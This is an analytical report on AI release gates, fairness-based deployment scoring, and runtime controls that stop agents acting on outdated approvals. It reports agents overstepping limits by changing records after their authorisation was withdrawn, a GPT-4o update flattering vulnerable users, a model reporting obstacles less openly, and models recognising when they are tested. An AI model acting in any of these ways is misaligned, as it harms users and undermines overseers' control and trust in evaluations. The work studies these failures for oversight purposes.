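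GPT-6.2 Astra was available at launch to paying ChatGPT users on several plans, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gone first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI still staged access to the riskiest abilities, planning to offer the version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity only to a small group with separate approval. Before widening its own use of the model, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

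In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi argues that alignment scores similar to its predecessor's mean OpenAI is losing ground, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in use. The scores alone cannot confirm his conclusion, but they are weaker evidence of safe behaviour than the same scores from a model that could not recognise a test.

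### Measurement error near a pass mark

If GPT-6.1 Astra did miss its standard by a small margin, repeating the same tests might have given a different result. A release gate turns a score into a decision, so the decision can flip when the score is near the threshold, as a CV label can.

Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it exceeds its authority in at most 5% of tasks. The test has 200 independent tasks, so the agent passes with up to ten violations. If its true violation rate is $p$, its chance of passing is

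$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{200}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that two tests of the same unchanged agent would lead to opposite decisions.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 4% | 82% | 30% |
| 5% | 58% | 49% |
| 6% | 34% | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

An agent that violates its limits in 6% of tasks should fail the test, but it passes about one time in three. If the developer repeats a failed test up to twice and accepts any pass, the agent's chance of passing rises to 71%. A fair gate therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how many attempts count and how to combine their results.

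A larger test makes the decision more reliable for agents whose violation rate is near 5% but not exactly 5%. With 2,000 tasks and a limit of 100 violations, the agent with a 6% rate would pass only about 3% of the time, and the one with a 4% rate would fail about 1% of the time. An agent at exactly 5% would still pass about half the time, however large the test.

The developer could instead require strong evidence that the rate is below 5%. With 200 tasks, the test would allow at most four violations, because an agent with a rate of exactly 5% would stay within that limit less than 5% of the time. The agent with a 6% rate would then almost never pass. But the acceptable agent with a 4% rate would pass only about one time in ten, and even one with a 2% rate would fail more than a third of the time. The developer has to decide whether it is worse to pass an unacceptable agent or fail an acceptable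 one, because a test of fixed size cannot make both mistakes less likely.

Labelling errors also shift the result. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of the runs that stayed within the rules, an agent that breaks the rules in 4% of runs appears to break them in almost 5%, and its chance of passing falls from 82% to about 59%. Testing on more tasks would not correct this. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, though it did not describe a release decision that flipped in this way.

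### Blocking on testers' judgement or on a measured failure

OpenAI had no test for what was wrong with the GPT-4o update, so a rule that only a measured failure may stop a release would have let it through. People who spend hours with a model can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, and some of OpenAI's testers apparently did.

Holding the update for a week would also have done little harm, because the previous version of GPT-4o still worked and users would only have waited longer for some improvements. Releasing the update exposed people who were asking ChatGPT for personal advice to a model that encouraged their worst impulses. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions they had made over the weekend.

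The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. They said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI has not reported how often testers said the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 18 good ones, and miss two bad ones. Acting on every objection might be worthwhile if each one delays an update by a few days, but not if it ends the project.

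Other people can also repeat a measurement, and developers can use it to check whether a repair worked. A remark about how a model feels to use is a poor target for a repair. It is also easier for a company to overrule when a competitor is about to launch, and outsiders cannot check whether the company took it seriously.

It is probably better to let testers' judgement delay an update while developers turn their concern into a test. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from users with bad plans or growing anger. Reviewers could then have counted the replies that encouraged the user, without knowing which version wrote each one. This would have taken days, and a large difference between the versions would have justified blocking the update.

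Since May 2025, OpenAI's rule has allowed it to block an update on testers' impressions alone, even if the test finds no difference. This seems right when the update might harm vulnerable people, because someone may get hurt while the company waits for a measured failure. If testers object only to the style, a release to volunteers would be more proportionate.

Developers also have to judge whether a measured decline should stop a release. OpenAI measured declines in GPT-5.6's respect for the user's intent and in how openly GPT-6.2 reports obstacles, and released both models. Either decision may have been reasonable, since a model can improve in more important ways. But a release gate that allows such exceptions binds the developer only if it specifies who may grant them and on what grounds.

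Neither kind of gate was likely to stop the Claude routing fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, an expert reading 100 replies would have had a 55% chance of seeing a misrouted one, and would probably have taken any flaw in it for an ordinary mistake. Users' complaints are often the first useful sign of such faults, and the sooner a developer can connect them with a recent change, the sooner it can roll that change back.

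## Scoring whether a system may stay in use

A system that has passed its release gate can later become unfit for use if its operators change one setting. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the face recognition system for their national database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter setting, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later.

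Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of fewer leads. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month, so roughly 10,500 fewer searches a month would have produced a potential match. It is unclear how many of those matches would have been correct.

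*Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, published in May 2026, proposes a formula to guide decisions about whether a system may stay in use. Its author, Khalid Alsayed, founded Ducaltus, an AI governance company. The table shows what an operator does in each of the scheme's five deployment states.

| State | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Deployable | Continues use with normal monitoring |
| Restricted | Limits use and increases oversight |
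| Reassessment required | Reviews the system before use continues |
| Escalated governance | Brings in higher-level oversight and restricts use |
| Blocked | Stops use until the system is stable |

The states are meant to support human judgement, not to switch systems off automatically.

### How the match threshold affects different groups

A face recognition system gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches the match threshold. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, but the size of these changes can differ between groups. The table gives an invented example.

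| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, group A | 2% | 0.1% |
| False positives, group B | 8% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, group A | 3% | 10% |
| False negatives, group B | 4% | 25% |

At the high threshold, the gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.3, but the gap between their false negative rates grows from 1 point to 15. The system has become fairer by the first measure and less fair by the second. A third measure, the ratio of the false positive rates, has not changed. Group B's rate is still four times group A's.

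Tests of real systems show the first of these effects. The National Physical Laboratory, which tests face recognition for the British government, examined another police system, NEC's NeoFace. Computer Weekly quotes the laboratory's finding that false positives rose at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that Black subjects had significantly more false positives at those thresholds than Asian or white subjects. In the national database system, the laboratory found settings at which Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women.

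### The disagreement index

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, introduced an index of how much such measures conflict. The calculation starts with each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate. It rescales each measure so that the lowest group gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and also ranks the groups on each measure. The index is then

$$FDI = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} D_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{ij} \right)$$

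Here $N$ is the number of measures. For each pair of measures, $D_{ij}$ is the average difference between the groups' rescaled values, and $R_{ij}$ is the average difference between their ranks. An index of 0 means complete agreement. The index has no fixed upper limit, because rank differences can be larger with more groups.

Alsayed tested the index on two face recognition models with a public collection of photos. The photos had no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names. The test therefore shows how the index behaves but not whether the models are biased. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for the other, which he interprets as substantial disagreement.

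His example of four groups does not support this. Accuracy falls from 90% in the first group to 83% in the last, while false positives rise from 5% to 10% and false negatives from 3% to 6%. The first group therefore does best on all three measures, and the last does worst.

The formula nevertheless gives 0.91 for these figures if accuracy goes in unchanged, because the rankings look opposite when high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Reversing the accuracy scale before applying the formula lowers the index to 0.02. The paper does not mention this step, so much of the reported disagreement may come from leaving it out. The example's accuracy of 90% also cannot be right, since a group with error rates of 5% and 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

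### The assurance score

The assurance scheme adds a measure of threshold sensitivity, which is how fast the index changes as the match threshold $t$ changes:

$$TSZ = \left| \frac{\partial FDI}{\partial t} \right|$$

In the earlier study, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.12 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.22, so the sensitivity over that range is 0.02/0.02 = 1. The index stayed at 1.10 between thresholds of 0.26 and 0.28, so the sensitivity there is 0.

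The assurance score combines the index, the sensitivity and the gaps in the two error rates between the best and worst groups:

$$DAS = \alpha(1 - FDI) + \beta(1 - \Delta FPR) + \gamma(1 - \Delta FNR) + \delta(1 - TSZ)$$

The four weights add up to 1. Suppose each is 0.25, the index is 0.2, the gaps are 0.05 for false positives and 0.10 for false negatives, and the sensitivity is 0.1. The score is

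$$0.25 \times (0.8 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.8875$$

If the index rises to 0.4 and the sensitivity to 0.9, the score falls to 0.6375, although neither error gap has changed.

Alsayed sets the weights by judging what matters in each field, and leaves tests of other weights to future work. The choice of weights can change the score substantially. In the second example, raising the weight on sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowering the weight on each of the other terms from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the score from 0.745 to 0.53.

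### The face recognition experiment

The experiment used FairFace, a collection of face photos balanced by race, gender and age. It compared a baseline model with two attempts to repair it. Balanced batch sampling evens out the groups in each training step, and focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model to classify. The last score in the table is recalculated with equal weights.

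| | Baseline | Balanced batches | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| Mean false positive rate | 10.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Mean false negative rate | 42.9% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| False positive gap | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.304 |
| False negative gap | 0.694 | 0.424 | 0.701 |
| Disagreement index | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Threshold sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Published score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
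| Score with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| State | Escalated governance | Restricted | Reassessment required |

Alsayed measures a repair's success by the change in the score, which is 0.23 for balanced batches and 0.04 for focal loss. But no single set of weights reproduces the published scores for both the baseline and the balanced model, even allowing for rounding. The weights may have differed between models, in which case the scores are not comparable, or the table may contain an error.

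The result for focal loss shows a more basic problem, which is that an operator who followed the scheme would treat a worse model more leniently. The model trained with focal loss was less accurate than the baseline and made more false positive and false negative errors. Its false positive gap was the same, and its false negative gap was slightly larger. It still moved to a milder state, apparently because the disagreement index and the sensitivity fell a little.

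#### What the ranges in the tables refer to

The experiment also varied the match threshold from 0.20 to 0.90 and assigned a state to each part of the range.

| Match threshold | State |
|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.35 | Blocked |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | Escalated governance |
| 0.55 to 0.72 | Reassessment required |
| 0.72 to 0.78 | Restricted |
| 0.78 to 0.90 | Deployable |

The paper gives no cut-offs for the assurance score, so another team could calculate a score and still not know which state it implies. The ranges above can't be used as cut-offs, because they would place the balanced model's score of 0.71 in "reassessment required", but its state is "restricted".

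The table describes the disagreement in each range only in words, such as "high" or "moderate", so readers cannot check how the boundaries were chosen. Its ranges would also let an operator move a system from "reassessment required" to "deployable" by raising the match threshold from 0.71 to 0.79, without improving the model.

That could be a mistake, because a low disagreement index doesn't guarantee that a system still works for everyone. In the earlier study, Alsayed found that at high thresholds, accuracy for the worst group fell sharply and the gap in false-negative rates between groups approached 1. The two studies used different models and photos, so the same thresholds may have different effects.

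### Problems with the score

Threshold sensitivity is a slope, so it has no upper limit, whereas each error gap is at most 1. Suppose three measures rank four groups identically until the operator raises the threshold by 0.02 and two neighbouring groups swap places on one measure. That swap alone adds about 0.17 to the index, which makes the slope about 8. With equal weights, this would push the assurance score below zero, even if the two groups' error rates were almost the same before and after.

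The slope also depends on the units of the threshold. Putting the same thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100 would make the slope 100 times smaller. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in slides that threshold values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. The Home Office has bought a replacement for the police algorithm, and a threshold or sensitivity measured on the old one would mean little for the new one.

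Averaging can also hide a severe failure in this score, which is the reason Princeton's reliability researchers kept safety out of their average. If a system always recognised people in one group and never recognised anyone in another, the false negative gap would lower the score by only 0.25 under equal weights.

The score also depends on which groups are compared. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (Alsayed, 2026) reports error rates for a system with 75.5% overall accuracy. Its false negative rates ranged from 14% to 31% across racial groups and from 11% to 50% across age groups. With equal weights, using the age gaps instead of the race gaps for both false positives and false negatives would lower the assurance score by about 0.07.

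Chance enlarges these gaps because each is the difference between the highest group and the lowest. If a system's underlying false negative rate were 40% in all seven groups of a test, with 200 pairs of photos per group, the measured gap would still average about 9 percentage points. That gap would lower the score by about 0.02, which is as large as the difference between the baseline and the focal loss model under equal weights.

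Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, offer a set of tests for medical AI that avoids some of these problems. Their measure of sensitivity is the share of patients whose classification changes when the threshold moves:

$$TFR(\tau, \tau_0) = \frac{\text{patients classified differently at } \tau \text{ and } \tau_0}{\text{all patients}}$$

If moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the result for 80 of 1,000 patients, the value is 0.08. It always lies between 0 and 1, and doctors can understand it without knowing how the score works.

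A system also has to pass each required test separately. On a large set of hospital records from people with diabetes, small changes in the input data altered 0.04% of decisions on average, within the 5% limit. But moving the threshold altered up to 49.1% of decisions, above the 10% limit, so the system failed that test. The default test tries thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90, a much wider range than most hospitals would consider, so this failure may be less serious than it looks. The software also reports the result for the narrower range of 0.30 to 0.70.

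### Stopping the state from flipping

A system's deployment state can flip when its score is near a cut-off, just as a release decision can. Suppose a system is deployable at 0.70 or above and restricted below that. If its scores average exactly 0.70 across repeated tests, with a standard deviation of 0.02, each monthly review has an even chance of either state. The state would then change about six times a year, although the system stayed the same.

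A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate cut-offs for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Here, the operator could restrict the system if its score fell below 0.67 and lift the restriction only if the score rose above 0.73. This would reduce the chance of a change at each review from 50% to about 7%, or less than one change a year.

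The disadvantage is a slower response to real decline. If the system's average score dropped to 0.68, a single cut-off at 0.70 would restrict it at 84% of reviews. With the lower cut-off, a deployable system would have only a 31% chance of restriction at the next review.

When errors can seriously harm people, it would be safer to keep restricting systems that score below 0.70 but require a score of at least 0.76 to lift the restriction. This would make the restriction slower to lift without delaying when it starts. A system that had recovered to an average of 0.80 would still meet the higher cut-off 98% of the time. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* includes no such rule, and nobody appears to have tested one with the paper's score.

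Bellibatlu and colleagues instead calculate a 95% confidence interval for a result, and pass or fail the system only if the whole interval is on one side of the limit. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and the testers need more data. An operator could combine the two methods by leaving the state unchanged after an inconclusive test, provided someone sets a deadline for the next test.

### Withholding decisions when models disagree

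Changing a whole system's state affects every case, including those it handles reliably. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead tried withholding only the decisions that depended on which of many similarly trained models made them.

The first experiment used 100 simple models, each trained on a random sample of the same data from COMPAS, a dataset about whether people commit further crimes. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another, whose result would depend entirely on which model a court used. Each model is deterministic, so rerunning it would never reveal this disagreement.

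The researchers measure agreement by the chance that two models picked at random give the same answer. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict "no" and $B_1$ predict "yes", this is

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 101 models, a split of 51 to 50 gives a value of about 0.5. The researchers withheld a prediction when the value was below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. Cases with a withheld prediction could then go to a person or another process.

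On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the average model had an error rate of 17%. Withholding predictions for the unstable cases reduced this to 8% on the rest. The error rate on the withheld cases was close to 40%.

With one type of model, the method withheld almost half of the COMPAS cases because they fell below the limit. On Old Adult, it withheld more predictions for men than for women. A second version began by combining models into small voting groups, which made them more stable. It withheld fewer cases and treated men and women more equally, but its error rate was 14%.

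In almost all of their tests, Cooper and colleagues found little difference in error rates between groups once they accounted for disagreement between models, although the gap could vary widely from one model to another. This casts further doubt on the small improvement from focal loss in the face recognition experiment, for which no repeated training or error margins are reported. Training the same model again might have changed its state.

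Like a majority vote, the method cannot correct a mistake that all the models share. It also requires training many models, which a police force that buys a finished product cannot do.

### Keeping the records behind a decision

Morgan's (2026) AI Governance Control Stack is meant to let an organisation reconstruct how a decision was made, not to calculate whether a system is fit for use. Morgan defines stability as "the reproducibility of accountability", meaning that the organisation can recover the model version, data, rules, explanations and warnings behind a decision.

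The stack has five layers above the model and its data:

1. A central record links each version of the model to its data, settings and rules.
2. Named people check at set times whether evidence shows that the controls work.
3. Logs store the context and explanation of each decision when the system makes it.
4. Monitoring and stress tests look for changes in behaviour.
5. Set limits trigger human intervention or a rollback.

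Such records would help explain the scores in the face recognition experiment. If the operator had stored the weights, match threshold and test results with each score, an auditor could repeat the calculation and see why the balanced model got 0.71 instead of 0.67. The records would also show whether a change of state followed a change in the model, the threshold or the scoring rules.

However, a system can be stable in Morgan's sense and still make arbitrary or harmful decisions, as long as the organisation documents them well. The proposal is also purely conceptual, and Morgan leaves testing it in an organisation to future research.

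Records also need to reach people who can act on them. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their system in September 2024 and had documents on the effect of the stricter threshold. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

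## Approvals that go out of date before an agent acts

An approval can be correct when it is given but wrong by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose an insurer lets an agent approve claims below $5,000 and requires a senior employee to approve larger ones. The agent approves a claim at $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. If the agent still pays on the old approval, the payment breaks the insurer's rule, even though neither the agent nor the rule has changed.

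An out-of-date approval is almost the reverse of a decision flip, because a relevant fact changes and the decision stays the same. Repeating the original request would not reveal the problem, because approving $4,800 was right at the time.

The example comes from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to stop such payments.

### How often agents act on outdated approvals

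Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents notice when their authority changes. Five models worked through 18 tasks that made lasting changes to records on test services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. Partway through a task, the test software withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with a change that the agent was no longer authorized to make.

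| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filter blocked some of its runs.

Without a signal, the agents could not have avoided many of these failures, because they could detect only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. But GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 of those 14 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 9.

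The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. An operator can't rely on an agent to check for changes, even when it has a tool to do so. Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the agent acts. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, and in 12 of those runs it had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

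Santos-Grueiro also built a check into the services that make the changes. It let no unauthorised change through, but this result was guaranteed because the test's scoring applied the same rule as the check. The check also refused no legitimate changes in this study, which is more informative. In separate timing tests, it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

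### One payment, step by step

Bhadane and colleagues separate an approval, which is a decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is permission to carry out the action now. A controller issues the allowances. It is ordinary software that applies fixed rules and makes no calls to a language model. The insurance payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent approves the claim at $4,800 and proposes the payment. The controller rebuilds the case from a log of events. It checks the approval, the agent's authority, the evidence, the version of the policy in force, and whether the insurer could reverse the payment or compensate for it.
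2. All the requirements hold, so the controller issues an allowance. It stores every input it used, including the estimate and the $5,000 limit.
3. The new estimate of $7,200 enters the log. Because the estimate is one of the stored inputs, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. The new amount needs senior approval, so the workflow holds the payment and sends the claim to a reviewer.
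4. The reviewer approves the claim, and this decision enters the log. The controller checks all the requirements again and issues a new allowance.
5. Immediately before paying, the software that holds the payment credentials asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the payment instruction.

An unrelated event, such as a change to the claimant's phone number, would not cancel the allowance. If the estimate went back to $4,800, the old allowance would stay cancelled, and the controller would have to decide again.

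The paper acknowledges that simply checking the amount just before payment would also work for this claim. Storing the inputs matters more when an approval depends on facts that no spending limit covers. In another of the paper's examples, a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the guidelines for an $8.2 million property and approves the insurance policy. An inspector then reports a fourth exception. A check of the property's value and the senior approval would still pass, since the value has not changed and the approval is on file. The controller cancels the allowance because the exceptions were among the stored inputs and have changed.

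Santos-Grueiro points out that a system can also go wrong by checking each condition separately. After the claim's estimate changes, a payment system might find an active approval and a current estimate, even though the approval was for the old estimate. To prevent this, a single justification $J$ must satisfy every condition $s$, written $\exists J\,\forall s$. The weaker rule $\forall s\,\exists J$ allows a different justification for each condition, so the system could combine two invalid approvals into one that nobody gave.

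### The replay of 42 cases

Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 scripted cases, 27 with failures and 15 without. They compared it with a system that checked each proposal only once.

| | Checks once | Checks again |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Affected actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
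| Actions that took effect but should not have | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Proposals sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

In the compensated case, the action was valid when the system sent it, but a relevant fact changed before the outside service finished, so the controller could only arrange a remedy. Both systems caught all eight failures that were already present when the agent made its proposal.

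The researchers deliberately designed the comparison system not to recheck approvals, so it could not have found one that had gone out of date. The gap of 15 to 0 is therefore not evidence that this controller is better than other safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that a system that applied the current policy just before dispatch could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. They also wrote the rules, cases and expected results, and used scripted proposals instead of a live agent.

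The replay is therefore best read as a software test. It shows that the controller follows its design in the situations its authors anticipated. Two of the four authors list Runctrl email addresses, and that name matches the paper's subject, so they appear to have a commercial interest in the approach.

### When test evidence no longer applies

An agent's general authority can also go out of date. A company might let an agent trade shares because it performed well in tests, then replace the agent's model or give the agent new tools. The earlier test results may not apply to the new system.

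Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority when such a change occurs. At time $t$, the evidence that counts is

$$E_t^* = \{\, e : \text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t) \,\}$$

Here $e$ is a piece of evidence, such as a test result, and $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions of the test still hold. The system works out which claims the valid and applicable evidence supports, such as "this model trades reliably". The company's policy then turns those claims into limits on what the agent may do, up to a ceiling set by the agent's owner.

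Each time these limits change, a version number goes up. Every authorised order carries the number in force when it was issued, and the software rejects an order with an old number.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The owner capped each order at $30,000, and the policy allowed the agent $10,000 based on the available evidence. When the market entered conditions that the tests had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose trades. The agent, which was unchanged throughout, regained its previous authority when market conditions returned to normal.

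Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, though Shajari does not report the new limits. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect, as intended. In another test, the software rejected an order it had authorised before the limits changed, and the broker never received it. With the same evidence after the market change, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000, so the method lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

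The design treats changes to prompts, memory and tools like a change of model. For example, an agent that rewrote its own memory might need human approval for live trades until someone tested the new version. But the experiments covered only a model replacement and a change in the market.

All 93 of the project's software tests passed, but 20 of them concern a security application that Shajari does not count as evidence. Recalculating the limits took about four microseconds, excluding the time to collect evidence or contact other systems. The study does not compare the system with a rival. Shajari wrote both the software and the tests, and has two pending patent applications in this area.

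Shajari's version number would not stop the insurance payment, because the new estimate leaves the agent's own limit at $5,000 and the version number therefore stays the same. Shajari proposes a separate version number for facts behind a single action, but the prototype does not include it. Bhadane and colleagues' controller covers this case, so a company might need both methods.

Valid, applicable evidence can still be misleading. Shajari acknowledges that an agent may behave differently in use than in a test it recognises. The formula does not account for this.

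### Which rules suit a runtime check

Checking again before an action helps only if software can apply the rule. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives four criteria for deciding whether it can, and uses them to sort the rules for an agent that buys supplies for a company. The table applies the criteria to two of those rules.

| Criterion | Orders above €5,000 need human approval | Supplier rankings must be fair |
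|---|---|---|
| Can software observe what matters before the action? | Yes, the amount and the approval are on record | Only partly, since bias may appear only across many rankings |
| Is the rule clear enough to decide? | Yes | No, it requires judgement |
| Is enforcement tolerable? | Usually, since only large orders wait | Doubtful, if a person must judge every ranking |
| Would a later review be too late? | Often, since the supplier may have begun work | Less often, since an audit can correct the method |

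Koch rates the spending limit as highly suitable for a runtime check and the fairness duty as unsuitable. For fairness, Koch recommends careful design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

A company could turn part of the fairness duty into a clear rule, such as requiring three quotes for every purchase. Software could enforce this rule, but an agent could collect three quotes and still rank the suppliers unfairly. Koch warns against replacing a broad duty with a narrow rule that misses its meaning.

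Even the spending limit needs careful wording, because an agent could split a €9,000 purchase into two €4,500 orders, and each would pass. To catch this, the check would have to add up related orders.

A clear rule can also fail because of old data. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads an outdated supplier record and sends an order to a company that is no longer approved. The list of approved suppliers is suitable for a runtime check, but the system does not apply it when it sends the order.

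Koch and Wellbrock also revise the criteria, adding one about whether logs could later prove what happened. If software can't enforce a rule in time but the logs would show a violation, they recommend an audit. Neither paper tests its criteria in an experiment. A useful experiment would test whether different people sort the same rules the same way.

### Changes that arrive late or never reach the log

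A controller can respond only to the changes it receives. If the $7,200 estimate is still in an employee's inbox, the controller will let the $4,800 payment through. It will also miss changes to any fact that nobody has listed as an input, and payments that an employee makes through another system. A program that misreads the estimate as $2,700 would cause the same wrong decision every time. Checking a sample of log entries against the original documents could reveal such errors, and checking bank payments against allowances could reveal payments made outside the system.

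The risk of an outdated approval grows with the time between approval and payment. Suppose the relevant facts of a claim change at random, on average once every ten days. If the payment goes out $d$ days after approval, the chance of a change in between is

$$1 - e^{-d/10}$$

The risk is 18% after two days and 0.4% after one hour, so paying sooner removes much of it without any new controls. Some systems change much faster than an insurance claim. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies how long a judge model's approval remains valid while the system it controls keeps changing.

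A change can also arrive after the last check but before the bank accepts the payment. Shajari notes that checking immediately before contacting an outside service shortens this gap but doesn't close it. The bank could close it only by checking the approval as part of accepting the payment.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation for cases where one service holds the approval and another holds the record the agent is trying to change. A reservation is a permission that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. But it can remain usable until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes legitimate actions more likely to miss their deadlines.

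### False stops and overloaded reviewers

The unnecessary stop in the 42-case replay happened because the controller had stored an exact amount. When the amount changed, the controller cancelled the allowance, even though the new amount was within the same approval limit. Storing only whether the amount was below the limit would have avoided the stop, but the controller might then miss a change that matters for another reason, such as one that suggests fraud.

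Treating every change as relevant would cause many more stops. Bhadane and colleagues wrote five more cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after the approval. A version that reacted to everything made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily, while the version that tracked only the listed inputs made no repeat decisions. The researchers had listed those inputs themselves, which would be harder to do in a real company.

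False stops can do harm too. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a rule that blocks all unlisted suppliers, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. Shajari warns that attackers could also cause stops deliberately by feeding the system false signs of trouble, so that it keeps reducing the agent's authority and cancelling its work.

Stops also create work for people. In the replay, the share of proposals sent to a person rose from 12% to 33%. Most of those cases contained failures, so a real company would probably see a smaller rise. If 2% of an insurer's 1,000 daily payments needed another review, and each took ten minutes, the reviews would take more than three hours a day.

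Reviewers who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them closely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" permissions. An agent can keep using these permissions after the facts have changed, which brings back the problem of outdated approvals.

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) suggests reserving human attention for risky actions. An agent could sort support tickets on its own and schedule payments within set limits on amount and supplier. Outside those limits it could only propose a payment, and a person would have to authorise any change to a live database. The paper also recommends tracking the cost of reviews, retries and monitoring per completed transaction, which would show whether the controls are becoming too expensive.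 It does not test these proposals. One of the three authors works at Ejento AI.

### Regression tests on recorded runs

A regression test checks whether a new version of a system still handles old cases correctly. For agents, Hydari and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of important and unusual cases and testing the agent on them before each release. Automatic checks, judge models or people score the full record of each run, including the agent's actions and final answer. The company releases the new version only if the scores stay within set limits.

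The insurance claim would make a good test case. A tester would approve the claim at $4,800, raise the estimate to $7,200, and check that the payment stops. If the old version of the agent rereads the claim before paying and the new version pays immediately, comparing their records step by step would show that the new version skips the second reading. The tester should also introduce the new estimate at different points, because an agent that notices a change before it prepares the payment may miss one that comes afterwards.

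A test that scores only whether the agent completed its task would miss actions taken after approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's official scoring gave every run full marks. A regression test therefore needs to record whether the approval was still valid when the agent took each action.

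Because agents vary between runs, testing each case once is not enough. Even 20 runs without a wrong payment would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The controller can be tested separately and needs far fewer repeats. Bhadane and colleagues replayed each of their cases three times and got identical decisions, as expected from software with fixed rules. But a replay like this uses recorded proposals, so the company still has to run the new agent itself.

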